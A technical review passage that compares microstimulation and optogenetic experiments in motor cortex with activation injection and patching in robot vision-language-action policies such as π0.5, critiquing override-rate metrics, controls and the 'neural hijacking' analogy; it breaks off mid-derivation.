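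Stimulating such a site drove the joints towards the same final posture wherever they started, even when this required movements in opposite directions on different trials. Stimulating other sites produced other final postures. The final hand positions formed a map of the space around the body that extended across primary motor and premotor cortex. Graziano and colleagues proposed that the two areas form a single map of this workspace, and later called it a map of actions. On this reading, activity at a site is a high-level command that specifies a posture, and the rest of the motor system produces the movement towards it.

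Strick (2002), in *Stimulating research on motor cortex*, objected that strong currents and long trains might activate tissue well beyond the electrode, in which case the complex movements would reflect a large and poorly defined region. Two decades later, Capaday tested both this objection and the interpretation of the fixed posture in eight anaesthetised cats.

Capaday recorded the electrical activity of 8 to 12 forelimb muscles and treated the responses as a vector, with one number per muscle. Two vectors can be compared by their correlation, which is the cosine of the angle between them after subtracting each one's mean. The correlation is sensitive to which muscles take part but doesn't depend on how hard they contract overall. For example, if stimulation produces responses of (4, 2, 0) in three muscles, the correlation with a doubled response of (8, 4, 0) is 1. If the third muscle joins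 in, giving (4, 2, 3), the correlation with the original response is 0.5.

Stimulation trains of 50 and 500 milliseconds activated the same muscles in nearly the same proportions, with an average correlation of 0.88 over 23 comparisons. Stronger currents did change the pattern. At one site, only a shoulder muscle responded near 30 microamps, but two more muscles also responded at 50. Capaday concluded that the effects of long trains do not spread further than those of short ones, and that Strick's worry about duration was mistaken.

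This conclusion goes further than the evidence. In two of the cats, Capaday also blocked inhibition at four sites with the drug bicuculline, which makes the local neurons fire in seizure-like bursts. The bursts activate cells over a radius of about 1.5 millimetres, three times the reach Capaday gives for the current. Yet the muscle patterns from the two methods correlated at 0.90. If activity can cover so much more cortex without altering the pattern, an unchanged pattern does not show that activity stayed local. The results do show that any extra spread caused by long trains makes little difference to the muscles, which is probably more important for anyone mapping movements.

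Capaday also placed the paw in widely different positions before each 800-millisecond stimulation train. It ended in nearly the same place each time, on average about a centimetre from where it ended when the limb had been hanging freely. This agrees with the monkey results. The muscle patterns also hardly changed with the starting position (average correlation 0.92). But only the movements from the hanging position looked natural. When the paw started above the end point, it first dropped under its own weight, and the muscles caught it on the way down. Other paths curved or reversed.

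A fixed pattern of muscle activity is enough to explain the fixed end point. Held at constant levels, the muscles around a joint behave roughly like a spring with stiffness K and resting angle θ₀. If gravity pulls the limb down with a constant torque G, the joint settles at

θ = θ₀ − G/K

The joint's final angle does not depend on its starting angle. With θ₀ at 90 degrees, G at 10 units and K at 1 unit per degree, the joint settles at 80 degrees whether it starts at 20 or at 120, and the system does not need to represent 80 degrees as a goal for this to happen.

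Adding a weight to the hand helps separate the two accounts. If the weight doubles G, the spring settles at 70 degrees, while a posture command should lead to a correction for the weight. Michael Graziano, Tyson Aflalo and Dylan Cooke ran this test on monkeys in 2005. At most sites the weighted hand still rose to about the same place, and at the others it ended up lower. The result at most sites counts against a purely passive spring. However, a very stiff spring would also sag only a little, and spinal reflexes could correct for the weight without a posture command from the cortex.

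Capaday similarly uses reflexes to explain Graziano's finding that stimulation at one site can activate either the muscle that bends the elbow or the one that straightens it, depending on the joint's angle. Stretching one of these muscles inhibits the motor neurons of the other, so the spinal cord could produce the switch while the cortex sends the same signal each time. Capaday also points to the hand paths in an earlier review from Graziano's group, *The Cortical Control of Movement Revisited* (Graziano, Taylor and colleagues, 2002), which curve and reverse much like those of the cats.

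The cat experiments are seriously limited because Capaday used ketamine, an anaesthetic that stops signals about limb position from reaching a cat's motor cortex, so the cortex could not adjust its output to the starting position. The tests of starting position also used only two cats. The experiments show that a fixed end point does not require a controlled movement, but they can't show that the movements evoked in awake monkeys are uncontrolled. The evidence roughly supports Capaday's conclusion that the monkey results could be a map of postures but are not a map of movements, since a natural reach would need many cortical points to become active in sequence.

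A researcher could easily make the same mistake with a robot. π0 outputs joint targets, and a separate low-level controller drives the arm towards them. If an intervention makes the policy keep outputting the same targets, the arm will reach the same posture from any starting point, which could be mistaken for evidence of a goal such as "reach for the plate". Moving the plate would test this. The arm should follow the plate if the intervention produced that goal, but it will return to the old spot if the intervention only fixed the targets.

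### Natural movements and the stimulation map

Evoked movements alone can't show what the cortex does when an animal moves voluntarily. In *Motor actions are spatially organized in motor and dorsal premotor cortex*, Chehade and Gharbawie (2023) first mapped the forelimb region of two monkeys with microstimulation, at 218 sites in one animal and 158 in the other. They then imaged the same cortex while the monkeys reached for an object with a precision grip or a power grip, reached without grasping, or held still. The imaging detects activity because active tissue uses more oxygen and looks slightly darker under red light.

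During reaching, the activity, visible as darkening of the cortex, formed separate patches that together covered less than 40% of the forelimb maps in primary motor cortex and dorsal premotor cortex. If a reach involved the whole forelimb region, most of the region should have darkened. The patches depended on the monkey actually moving, and they were fewer and smaller when a second signal told it to stop as it was starting to reach. When the monkey only watched an experimenter do the task, primary motor cortex stayed near its baseline, while the premotor signal followed a similar course to that during the monkey's own movements.

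Chehade and Gharbawie interpret the patches as subzones rich in neurons tuned for particular actions, which fits the general idea behind Graziano's map. The patches are weaker evidence for the specific claim that different sites hold different actions, because their layout was much the same in all three movement conditions and the conditions differed mainly in the strength of the activity. All three conditions included a reach, so a wider range of actions might reveal a clearer division. The 40% figure also depends on the statistical threshold for calling a pixel active. The optical signal peaks two to three seconds after the movement ends, far too late to distinguish selecting an action from carrying it out.

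### What light does to tissue

Electric current excites any axon near the electrode tip, whatever type of cell it belongs to. Optogenetics removes much of this ambiguity because researchers can use a virus or selective breeding to put a light-sensitive protein into only one class of neurons. The most common of these proteins is channelrhodopsin-2, a channel in the cell membrane that opens in blue light and lets in positive ions, which make the cell fire. Neighbouring cells without the protein do not respond directly to the light. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that researchers can map causes as well as correlations because they can activate or silence chosen neurons.

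Optical stimulation can target a type of cell without confining its effects to one location. Visible light scatters within about a tenth of a millimetre of brain tissue, and the light-sensitive protein sits in axons and dendrites as well as in cell bodies, so light can fire a labelled neuron whose body lies outside the lit area, much as current does. Infrared light focused through a two-photon microscope can excite individual neurons, though only a limited number at a time. An ordinary light pulse also makes the labelled cells fire in synchrony, a problem it shares with microstimulation.

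Researchers studying what motor areas contribute use light more often to silence them than to stimulate them. Some light-sensitive proteins silence a cell directly, by pumping ions across its membrane or letting chloride in. Another method is to put channelrhodopsin in inhibitory neurons and excite them with light, which silences the excitatory neurons around them. In *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* (2019), Li, Chen and colleagues compared these methods in mice. Exciting the inhibitory neurons silenced the cortex more effectively than the pumps did, and a light-gated chloride channel was the most powerful tool.

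Silencing motor cortex with light also affects neurons well beyond the illuminated area. In mice, the silencing typically covers a radius of about a millimetre, which is large compared with a mouse's motor areas. Scattered light accounts for only part of this spread. Cortical neurons excite one another strongly, so silencing one group reduces the input to its neighbours, which then fire less too. Narrowing the beam therefore does less to confine the silencing than one might expect.

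The same coupling can produce a stranger result. Over some range of light intensity, Li and colleagues found that the inhibitory neurons they were exciting fired less. A simple model explains how. Let E and I be the changes in firing of the excitatory and inhibitory neurons when light adds a drive h to the inhibitory ones. With some convenient connection strengths, the steady state satisfies

E = 2E − 2I

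I = 2E − I + h

The first equation gives E = 2I. Substituting this into the second gives I = −h/2 and E = −h. The light initially raises inhibitory firing, which lowers excitatory firing. But the inhibitory neurons get much of their input from the excitatory ones, and once that input falls far enough, they fire less than they did before the light came on. This happens only if the excitatory neurons excite each other so strongly that the network would be unstable without inhibition. In that case, assuming that the illuminated neurons are more active gets the sign of the change wrong.

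After the light went off, Li and colleagues saw a rebound, a period of extra firing that grew with the dose of light. If a mouse licks in the wrong direction shortly after silencing, the cause may be the rebound rather than the silencing itself. Gradually dimming the light reduces the rebound but makes the timing of the silencing less precise. This is a problem for delayed-response tasks, where researchers often silence an area during part of the delay and attribute the animal's error to missing activity in that period.

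Light also heats the brain, including cells without any light-sensitive protein. In *Thermal constraints on in vivo optogenetic manipulations* (2019), Owen, Liu and Kreitzer measured increases of 0.2 to 2°C with commonly used light settings, enough to reduce firing in several brain regions. In the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, light alone made mice turn more to one side. Experimenters therefore need a simple control in which they shine the same light into animals that lack the protein. Any resulting change in those animals' behaviour is an effect of heat.

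The loss of input to neighbours has a direct equivalent in a network that runs a robot, but heating and rebound do not. Setting a component to zero changes what every later component receives, and some of their activations may rise when a simple reading of the intervention predicts that they should fall. Researchers can check this by saving all the activations from the altered run.

### Predicting the effect before stimulating

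Neuroscientists usually find a useful stimulation site by trial and error. According to *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity* (Nejatbakhsh, Fumarola and colleagues, 2024), the neurons at such a site must respond to something relevant to the behaviour, and stimulating them must substantially affect the rest of the circuit. Recordings during a task can reveal what the neurons respond to. The researchers asked whether they could predict the effect of stimulation from recordings of a monkey sitting quietly in the dark.

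They used a grid of 96 electrodes over 4 by 4 millimetres of prefrontal cortex. The prediction relies on an idea from the study of dynamical systems. If the neurons at electrode A drive those at electrode B, then B's recent activity contains traces of A's. To look for them, collect B's activity at several past moments into one vector,

(x(t), x(t − τ), …, x(t − (d − 1)τ))

where τ is the time between samples and d is their number, and see how well these vectors allow one to reconstruct A's activity. Good reconstruction of A from B suggests that A influences B. The researchers then stimulated single electrodes with 15 microamps at 200 pulses a second for 120 milliseconds, too weakly to move the monkey's eyes, and compared activity across the grid before and after.

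The effects generally weakened with distance, but activity changed strongly at some distant electrodes, and these differed depending on which electrode was stimulated. Activity changed more at electrodes where the resting data had shown a significant influence from the stimulated electrode, even after the researchers controlled for distance. Several standard methods of inferring influence, such as Granger causality, which tests whether A's past improves a forecast of B, did not give consistent predictions in both monkeys.

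The result suggests that much of the spread follows the circuit's own connections and isn't random. The experiment still has two limitations for studying actions. The researchers compared activity only after the stimulation train had ended, to avoid electrical interference, so they missed the immediate response. They also predicted changes in neural activity within a small patch of cortex and did not test behaviour.

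In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how stimulation would change behaviour. Two monkeys saw an image and then chose which of two alternatives it matched, while the researchers stimulated the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area that responds to objects. To pick the sites, they trained an artificial vision network whose units lie on a sheet, with similar units close together. They matched positions on this sheet to the electrodes by comparing responses to thousands of images. Then they simulated stimulation in the network and chose the combinations of site and images with the largest predicted effect on the choice.

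In the simulation, stimulation changes the activity of a unit at distance d from the electrode by

Δr(d) = min(r₀ + γf, 200) · e^(−d/λ)

where r₀ is a baseline of 30 spikes a second, f is the pulse rate, γ converts pulse rate into extra firing, and λ is a length that grows with the current. The minimum caps the effect at 200 spikes a second. At a distance of λ, the effect has fallen to 37% of its value at the tip. This is a smooth hill of activity, so it leaves out the scatter that Histed and colleagues saw, though it may be a fair approximation when averaged over many neurons.

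In the first experiment, the sizes of the predicted and actual shifts in choices correlated at 0.58 in one monkey and 0.53 in the other, but the average shift was not significantly different from zero. The second experiment used more candidate sites and only one monkey, because the signals from the other's implant had deteriorated. Stimulation shifted choices in the intended direction (p = 0.043), but the correlation between predicted and actual shifts was only 0.09. Neither experiment showed both that the method shifts behaviour and that the model can predict which sites will shift it most. Mehrer and colleagues also did not have time to stimulate randomly chosen sites with random images, so the shift in the second experiment could be one that any stimulation in that area would produce.

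## How activation injection is done in robot policies

An electrode excites whichever axons pass close to its tip, so a neuroscientist can choose the place and the current but has little control over the resulting pattern of activity. In a robot policy, a researcher can set the pattern exactly, but it is hard to know which pattern to set because most combinations of activation values never occur in the network. Activation injection avoids this problem by copying activity that the policy produced in another episode.

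### From the recording to the score

Grant and colleagues carry out the procedure in five steps:

1. Run the policy on one task, the source, with the correct instruction. If the robot succeeds, keep the activations from every call to the network.
2. Choose the layers and token positions to overwrite.
3. Start a second task, the destination, which differs from the source in its instruction, its scene or both.
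4. At each call, replace the live activations at the chosen places with the source's activations from the same point in its recording. The remaining layers compute as usual, the robot carries out the resulting actions, and the next call receives new images.
5. Compare the rollout with undisturbed rollouts of both tasks, and note whether the robot completed the destination task.

Let A be the source episode, B the destination episode and h(t) the activity of layer ℓ at call t. The replacement rule is then

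h_B(t) ← h_A(t), for every chosen layer ℓ and every call t

Everything outside the chosen places still comes from the destination episode, including the earlier layers, the other token positions and the camera images.

Searching for the right places to inject activations takes a lot of computation. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that even a single-pass version of the method needs a separate pass for each layer and position. Injection needs a separate rollout each time, so testing 18 layers one at a time, on ten tasks with 20 episodes each, would take 3,600 rollouts. In their main experiment on π0.5, Grant and colleagues overwrite only the last two of the action expert's 18 layers.

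It also matters where in a layer the activations are replaced. Grant and colleagues usually replace the whole residual stream after the layer's attention and feed-forward network have both added to it. SmolVLA's code bypasses the function they would need to intercept, so in that policy they replace only what the feed-forward network adds, which is a much weaker intervention. In a separate test, they gave SmolVLA a meaningless instruction and tried to restore the task by patching. Replacing the whole stream at the instruction tokens restored the task in 44 of 50 trials, while replacing only the feed-forward outputs restored it in none.

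Injection is easy to confuse with other ways of editing activations. The table shows four of them applied to a site that initially holds the values (2, −1, 3).

| Intervention | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Replace the activity with a recording, here (0, 4, 1) | (0, 4, 1) |
| Adding a direction | Add a fixed vector, here (1, 1, 0) | (3, 0, 3) |
| Clamping neurons | Hold chosen neurons at a constant, here the second at 10 | (2, 10, 3) |
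| Ablation | Set the activity to zero, or to its average | (0, 0, 0) |

Clamping and adding a direction preserve most of what the policy has computed about the current scene. Injection and ablation discard it at the chosen site, but injection replaces it with activity from a working episode.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* why this substitution is useful. Ablating a site removes every kind of information it carries, whereas copying activity from another run changes only what differs between the two runs. For example, when a language model is completing "The Colosseum is in", copying activity from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while copying it from the Italian version of the original sentence changes only the language.

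This advantage depends on how similar the two runs are. Two robot tasks in different scenes differ in objects, positions, instructions and length, so injecting activations from one into the other can show that something transferred but not what. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses more closely matched pairs, such as "pick up the banana" and "pick up the apple" in scenes where the two objects swap positions.

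### From language models to robots

Activation injection extends activation patching, which researchers developed on language models from about 2020. Other names for patching include causal tracing, resample ablation and the interchange intervention described earlier. In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues made similar edits in a small network that had learned to move a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. They found eleven channels that tracked the goal's position and could partly redirect the mouse by editing those channels by hand or by combining activity from different runs.

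Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, brought this kind of work to VLAs, though they clamped neurons and did not copy activity. Their method starts from the output of a feed-forward network, which is a weighted sum:

output = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ

Here fᵢ is the activity of neuron i and wᵢ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the stream. We can translate each wᵢ into the words it would make most likely if the model were writing text. Häon and colleagues picked neurons whose top words included "fast" or "slow" and held their activity at a constant value.

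The first experiments were in simulation on OpenVLA, the predecessor of OpenVLA-OFT. They involved clamping 10 or 20 neurons at a range of strengths, with ten rollouts on each of ten long tasks. On average, the robot's hand moved 27.73% further with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones. The difference was significant in all ten matched comparisons, but its size ranged from about 0.1 to 1.4 standard deviations. In a similar test with "up" neurons, clamping those in the second half of the layers had about twelve times the effect of clamping those in the first half.

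Häon and colleagues then tested a physical arm running π0-FAST, a version of π0 that writes its actions as tokens. They clamped six neurons at a time and ran each condition ten times. Clamping the "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy penguin along a lower path, and clamping the "slow" neurons produced smaller movements per step. The "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference, perhaps because the arm already moved high and fast. Clamping six random neurons at the same strength also had little effect. Adding the words to the instruction had less effect than clamping the corresponding neurons.

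In the speed test, the robot executed only the unsteered actions. At each moment, the researchers also computed what the steered versions of the policy would have done. The comparison is fair because every version received the same images, but it doesn't show that a steered robot would move slowly through a whole task.

The results of Häon and colleagues support the claim that activating these neurons can change a movement. They don't support the paper's description of these directions as causally linked to action selection, because speed and height describe how the arm carried the penguin, and the policy had already selected the penguin and the basket.

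### Injection in six policies

Grant and colleagues injected whole activation patterns into six policies on four simulated benchmarks and looked for changes in the task itself. The policies were π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA, X-VLA (about 0.9 billion parameters), GR00T N1.5 (a 3-billion-parameter model for humanoid robots) and ACT (a small policy for two-armed robots that takes no instructions). Three forms of injection are relevant here.

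In null injection, the source episode has the correct instruction and the destination episode has an empty one. This tests whether the recorded activity can make up for the missing instruction. On π0.5, Grant and colleagues injected activity from the VLM pathway and measured how much of the lost success came back:

recovery = (injected − empty) / (normal − empty)

On the suite of spatial tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 88% of trials normally and in 62% with an empty instruction. Injection recovered 62% of the difference, bringing the success rate to about 78%. With 50 trials per condition, this gain could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The recovery was clearer on the suite with varied objects, at 69%, and on the suite where ten goals share a scene, at 88%.

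By contrast, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 14 to 15% of trials when given an empty instruction and injected activity. Yet with an empty instruction and no injection, it succeeded in nearly every trial on the suite with varied objects. If these runs are comparable, the injection lowered success far more than the missing instruction did, and the low success rate is weak evidence of how the policy uses language.

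In same-scene injection, the two episodes have the same objects on the table but different targets, which makes it close to the swap that would support a claim about selection. When Grant and colleagues ran π0.5 with one instruction and injected activity recorded under another, the policy produced the injected behaviour in 93.3% of cases. OpenVLA-OFT was more resistant, with success rates from 72% to 88%.

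In cross-task injection, the two episodes are different tasks, often with different scenes. The robot nearly always failed the destination task, with π0.5 completing it in 2.6% of episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 5.0%. Failure alone is weak evidence, since almost any large disturbance would cause it. More interestingly, some of the policies moved as they had in the source episode. The table gives two versions of the override rate, the share of cases in which the injected behaviour prevailed.

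| Policy | Episodes | Headline override rate | Rate with ties counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% by commands, 52.8% by hand velocity |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% by hand velocity |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% |

The result for π0.5 is the same either way, but the other models' results need more careful interpretation. For SmolVLA, the weaker replacement could account for much of the difference from π0.5. Episode counts also overstate the amount of independent evidence. For example, OpenVLA-OFT's 1,079 episodes come from 180 task pairs, each run with six choices of layer.

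### What the override rate measures

A robot command on these benchmarks is a list of seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for turning it and one for the gripper. Grant and colleagues compare the direction of the injected robot's command, a, with the commands from the undisturbed source and destination rollouts:

Δ = cos(a, a_source) − cos(a, a_destination)

The cosine is 1 when two commands point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If Δ is above 0.05, the case counts as source behaviour, and if it is below −0.05, it counts as destination behaviour. Anything in between is a tie, which the headline rate excludes:

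override rate = source cases / (source cases + destination cases)

Suppose 100 cases include 40 that resemble the source, none that resemble the destination and 60 ties. The override rate excludes ties, so it is 40/40, or 100%, although most cases showed no clear preference. X-VLA's result is similar. Its rate is 99.8% without ties, but only 39.5% of all its steps lean towards the source, so at least 60% must have been excluded as ties. This supports the claim that X-VLA's commands seldom clearly favoured the destination, which is much weaker than the claim that the injected task took over.

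The rate also depends only on which rollout the command resembles more, even if it resembles neither. Suppose the source task moves the hand right and slightly up, in the direction (1, 0.1), while the destination task moves it left, in the direction (−1, 0). If the injected robot moves its hand straight up, the cosine between that direction and the source's is 0.10, and the cosine with the destination's is 0. The case counts as source behaviour, although the hand moves almost at right angles to the source's path.

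Heimersheim and Nanda warn about a related problem with patching metrics that subtract one answer's score from another's. Damage to the model can lower the original answer's score, which moves the difference towards the other answer even if the patch carried no information about it, so they advise checking the two scores separately. For a robot, that means reporting both cosines as well as their difference.

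The override rate can depend heavily on how movement is measured. For GR00T, it is 57.0% by command direction but only 6.7% by hand velocity. Ties can't explain this gap, since they make up only 5.6% of the hand-velocity cases. Nor can the smaller hand-velocity sample, which has 180 episodes instead of 270. Even if all 90 missing episodes had been source-like by command direction, about 36% of the remaining 180 would be too.

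One possible explanation is that commands include the gripper and hand velocity does not. Suppose a command has only two components, sideways movement and the gripper. If the source command is (0.3, 1), the destination command is (−0.3, −1) and the injected robot's command is (−0.3, 1), the injected command has a cosine of 0.83 with the source and −0.83 with the destination. It therefore counts as strong source behaviour, even though the hand is moving towards the destination. The hand's movement is probably the better guide to which object the robot selected.

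Grant and colleagues also compared whole hand paths on π0.5, stretching one path in time to fit the other before measuring the distance between them. By this measure, 87.0% of 338 episodes were closer to the source, compared with 98.5% by command direction. On the suite of long tasks, the figures were 45.8% by path and 95.8% by command direction. They attribute this to injected rollouts that ended early and so looked closer to the shorter destination path. That may be right, but an arm that followed the source briefly and then drifted off would produce the same pattern. The long-task result also rests on 24 episodes.

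*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models* avoids the either-or classification. Let x₀ be the predicted path without any patch, x_p the path with the patch, and x_r the path when the instruction names the other object in the same scene. The shift is

E = (x_p − x₀) · (x_r − x₀) / |x_r − x₀|²

If changing the instruction moves the hand's predicted position 20 centimetres to the right and the patch moves it 7 centimetres to the right, E is 0.35. A patch that moves the hand straight up scores 0. A damaged policy should also average about 0, as long as the damage does not favour one direction. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models* patches only the first call of an episode, so E describes the initial plan and not what a robot would go on to do.

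*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) records the policy's inputs throughout one successful rollout, then reruns the policy at each recorded moment under different instructions, with the same images, joint positions and starting noise. This design would also work for injection. It covers a whole task and keeps the scenes the same across conditions, but it can't show whether the robot would recover from an error.

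### Controls and their laboratory counterparts

An override rate needs to be compared with the rate expected if the injected content did not matter. The simplest comparison is a rollout without injection. On versions of π0.5 trained with different amounts of data, Grant and colleagues found source behaviour in 54 of 54 rollouts with injection and 1 of 54 without it. Trials without current served the same purpose in the experiments on area MT.

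Injecting activations may disturb a policy regardless of their content. Optogenetics experiments control for a similar problem by shining light into animals without an opsin, the light-sensitive protein. The equivalent control for a policy is to inject activations from the same stage of another episode of the same task. This repeats the procedure with content that should change nothing important.

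*Act with Intent* (2026) ran this control on a policy with a separate internal stream for the robot's intended behaviour. The robot succeeded in 50%, 70% and 32% of trials on three tasks when the injected activity came from the same task and stage. When it came from the wrong stage, average success fell to 7.3% for early activity and 5.5% for late activity. The content clearly mattered, since all these injections were equally strong. But the control also shows that overwriting the stream itself lowers success, by an amount that varies by task. On π0.5 this effect can be small. When Grant and colleagues injected normal activity back into the same task, success on the suite with ten goals was 91.0%, against 91.9% without injection.

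A drug placed just beside the target tests something different, which is whether the same dose would have the same effect elsewhere. If it does, the effect is not specific to the target. For activations, the nearest equivalent is a vector of the same length that points in a random direction:

h_B(t) ← r(t) · |h_A(t)|

where r(t) is a random vector of length 1. Grant and colleagues tried this on π0.5, in the same two layers as the main experiment. In 50 episodes, 22% looked like the source, 42% looked like the destination and 36% were ties. When they simply asked which cosine was larger, the source won in exactly half. The robot never completed the destination task.

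In this first run, the robot had the source task's instruction, which could have pulled its movements towards that task. Grant and colleagues repeated the test in 200 episodes with the destination task's instruction, and the robot's movements were closer to the source task's in 45.5% of them. The cosine similarities to both tasks averaged close to zero, so the robot's movements resembled neither. In π0.5, therefore, the content of the recorded activations matters, and a large disturbance alone does not produce the override.

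The random control also changes how to interpret the other policies' rates. An undisturbed robot scores near 0%, but a robot whose behaviour has broken down scores about 50%, because its movements are equally unlike both tasks. SmolVLA's 52.1% (confidence interval 48.4 to 55.7%) is therefore no evidence that the source task took over. A different classification of its rollouts on one benchmark counted only 12.4% as source behaviour, with the destination behaviour mostly intact. X-VLA's 52.8% by hand velocity is only slightly above the level expected from a broken policy. Grant and colleagues ran the random control on π0.5 alone, so the chance level for the other policies is a guess.

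Shuffling the recording tests whether its order matters, because the robot receives real source activity from the wrong moments. A similar laboratory test would deliver the same number of stimulation pulses at scrambled times. If injection makes π0.5 replay a sequence of movements, shuffling should largely destroy the effect, but the override rate fell only from 100% to 70%, 83% and 74% in three versions of π0.5, and to 87% in a fourth.

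This result probably reflects the measure as much as the policy. If the source task moves the hand to the right at every step, with small changes in height, and the destination task moves it to the left, any source command resembles the other source commands more than it resembles the destination commands. Even a shuffled sequence then gets a high score. The high override rate on π0.5 is therefore good evidence that the injected activity pulls the arm in the source's general direction, but weaker evidence that the robot reproduces the source's movements in order. The comparison of whole paths is more relevant to the claim about order.

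A failed injection needs a different control, because the replacement may never have reached the computation that produces the actions. For example, when Grant and colleagues injected activity recorded from ACT on one task into its run on another, the output was bit-for-bit identical. A policy that ignored the content of a working replacement might behave similarly, but an exact match suggests that the code wrote the recorded activity somewhere the policy did not read. Grant and colleagues therefore do not count ACT as evidence about cross-task injection.

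They checked their replacement code on the other policies by writing a layer's own activity back into it and confirming that the actions did not change. This shows that the code does no damage, but code that was never connected to the policy would pass the test too. A better check is to inject something that should have a large effect, such as strong noise, and confirm that the actions change. Neuroscientists likewise need to check that a drug reached its target when it has no effect on behaviour. Katz and colleagues did this by recording from neurons in LIP and confirming that the drug had silenced them.

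Even when a replacement reaches the right place, a weak effect is hard to interpret. *STAGE* (2026) patched one middle layer of OpenVLA on 100 examples, using activity from an instruction that named a different target. The patch changed the actions considerably, by 1.135 on average, compared with a difference of 1.290 between the actions for the two targets. But it moved them closer to the new target's action in only 37% of cases. It is unclear whether this is better than chance, which would be below 50% here because a random change of that size usually moves an action further from any given target action. *STAGE* sensibly treats the test as preliminary and does not conclude that the policy ignores the information in that layer.

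### Trials on a physical arm

Grant and colleagues avoided several of these problems in their test on a physical arm, a UR10e. They first trained π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks with 335 demonstrations, after which it succeeded in 160 of 210 ordinary trials. They then injected activity in both directions between a pair of tasks, again in the last two layers of the action expert and while giving the policy the destination task's instruction. Each direction had two controls, one without injection and one with random vectors of the same length. They also matched the policy's starting noise to that of the source episode, which they had not done in the simulated runs.

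Each trial was scored by whether the robot performed the source task, the destination task or neither. This is a much more demanding measure than the direction of a command, because a robot that only drifts towards the source object gets no credit for the source task. With injection in one direction, the robot performed the injected task in all 26 trials, and with injection in the other direction, it did so in 18 of 26. Rates in the control conditions were near zero, and the random vectors made the arm move incoherently.

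The eight failures came from a soft toy that was hard to grasp. In all 26 trials of that direction, the arm first reached for the injected target and turned to something else only after failing to grip it. The success rate of 18 in 26 therefore understates how often the injection redirected the arm, so experimenters should score the choice of object separately from the grasp.

With 26 trials, the results are compatible with true rates of about 87 to 100% in one direction and 50 to 83% in the other. Both ranges are far above the controls, so the small sample is not a serious concern for this pair of tasks. But the experiment covers only one pair and one policy. The arm also kept reaching for the recorded position even after the researchers moved the object.

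## When an intervention replaces the computation instead of engaging it

A strong enough intervention near a system's output will produce an action regardless of what the system was about to do. The action shows what the output stage can do, but little about how the system normally chooses actions. Motor neuroscientists ran into this problem when they used long trains of current to evoke whole-arm movements.

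### Current that takes over the muscles

In 2011 Darcy Griffin, Paul Cheney and colleagues asked how such a stimulation train affects a monkey's own muscle activity. Suppose holding a posture already activates a muscle to level b, and stimulation alone would drive it to level s. If the two signals add, the muscle's activity should reach b + s. If stimulation blocks and replaces the monkey's own signals, the activity should reach s, whatever its level beforehand.

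Researchers stimulated 42 sites in the primary motor cortex of two monkeys and recorded from 24 muscles of the arm and hand. The monkeys were reaching for food or a handle, or flexing and extending the wrist. Each stimulus train had 100 pulses at 200 per second, with a current of 60 or 120 microamps, strong enough to bring the hand to a consistent end point.

At one site, the muscles that extend the wrist were active at about 295 microvolts when the monkey held its wrist extended and about 53 when it held its wrist flexed. Stimulation raised their activity to 827 microvolts in both postures. If stimulation simply added a fixed amount, the increase of 774 from the lower level would have brought the higher one to 1,069. Stimulation changed the flexor muscles' activity in opposite directions, raising it from a low level to 358 microvolts in one posture and lowering it from about 466 to 383 in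 the other.

Griffin and colleagues found opposite changes like these in 41 pairs of a stimulation site and a muscle. Across these pairs, muscle activity during stimulation at one hand position matched activity at the other, with a correlation of 0.92 and a slope of 0.99, where 1 would mean equal levels. The other 557 pairs showed the same match. The researchers called this "neural hijacking". More current produced more activity, so the muscles had not reached their maximum. The monkeys were not reacting to the stimulation either, since 96% of the responses began sooner than a monkey can react to a touch.

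The proposed mechanism is that impulses collide. An impulse that starts partway along an axon travels in both directions and cancels any natural impulse coming the other way. If stimulation pulses arrive more often than natural impulses, few natural ones get through. This is a hypothesis for motor cortex because the researchers recorded from muscles, not the stimulated cells. By Stoney's formula, 120 microamps directly excites average cells only within about 0.3 millimetres of the electrode, while the cells that supply a muscle can be spread over several millimetres. Complete replacement therefore probably also requires activity to spread along axons, or inhibition to silence cells further away.

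The monkey's own effort also seems to have stopped at some point during the train, though the stimulation hid this. When the current ended, muscle activity fell to near zero instead of returning to its earlier level, and new voluntary activity began about 300 milliseconds later.

Hijacking alone would produce the common end points behind Graziano's map of actions, because muscles held at fixed levels of activity pull a limb to the same posture from any starting point. Capaday found similarly fixed muscle patterns in anaesthetised cats, but Griffin's monkeys were awake and doing a task, so anaesthesia can't explain Griffin's result. Stimulation still shows which muscles a site can drive, but not whether the site drives them in that combination during a natural reach, because the current removes the natural activity we would need to observe.

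### Playback in a flow-matching policy

Activation injection in π0.5 has a similar problem, which we can derive exactly. Grant and colleagues overwrite the residual stream with recorded activations at all 50 action positions in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. After the last layer, only a fixed readout remains, which converts the stream at each action position into v, the direction in which the expert refines that action. The current images, the instruction and the robot's posture can influence v only through the overwritten stream, so v must equal its recorded value. The replacement one layer earlier makes no difference, because the replacement in the last layer erases its effects.

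π0.5 turns noise into actions by the same rule as π0, as *DriftingVLA* (2026) sets out. Let ε_A be the starting noise of a source chunk, a_A the finished source actions, and v₁ to v₁₀ the directions at the ten steps. In the source episode,

a_A = ε_A + 0.1 · (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₀)

The injected run starts from its own noise, ε_B, but takes the same ten directions:

a = ε_B + 0.1 · (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₀)

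Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

a = a_A + (ε_B − ε_A)

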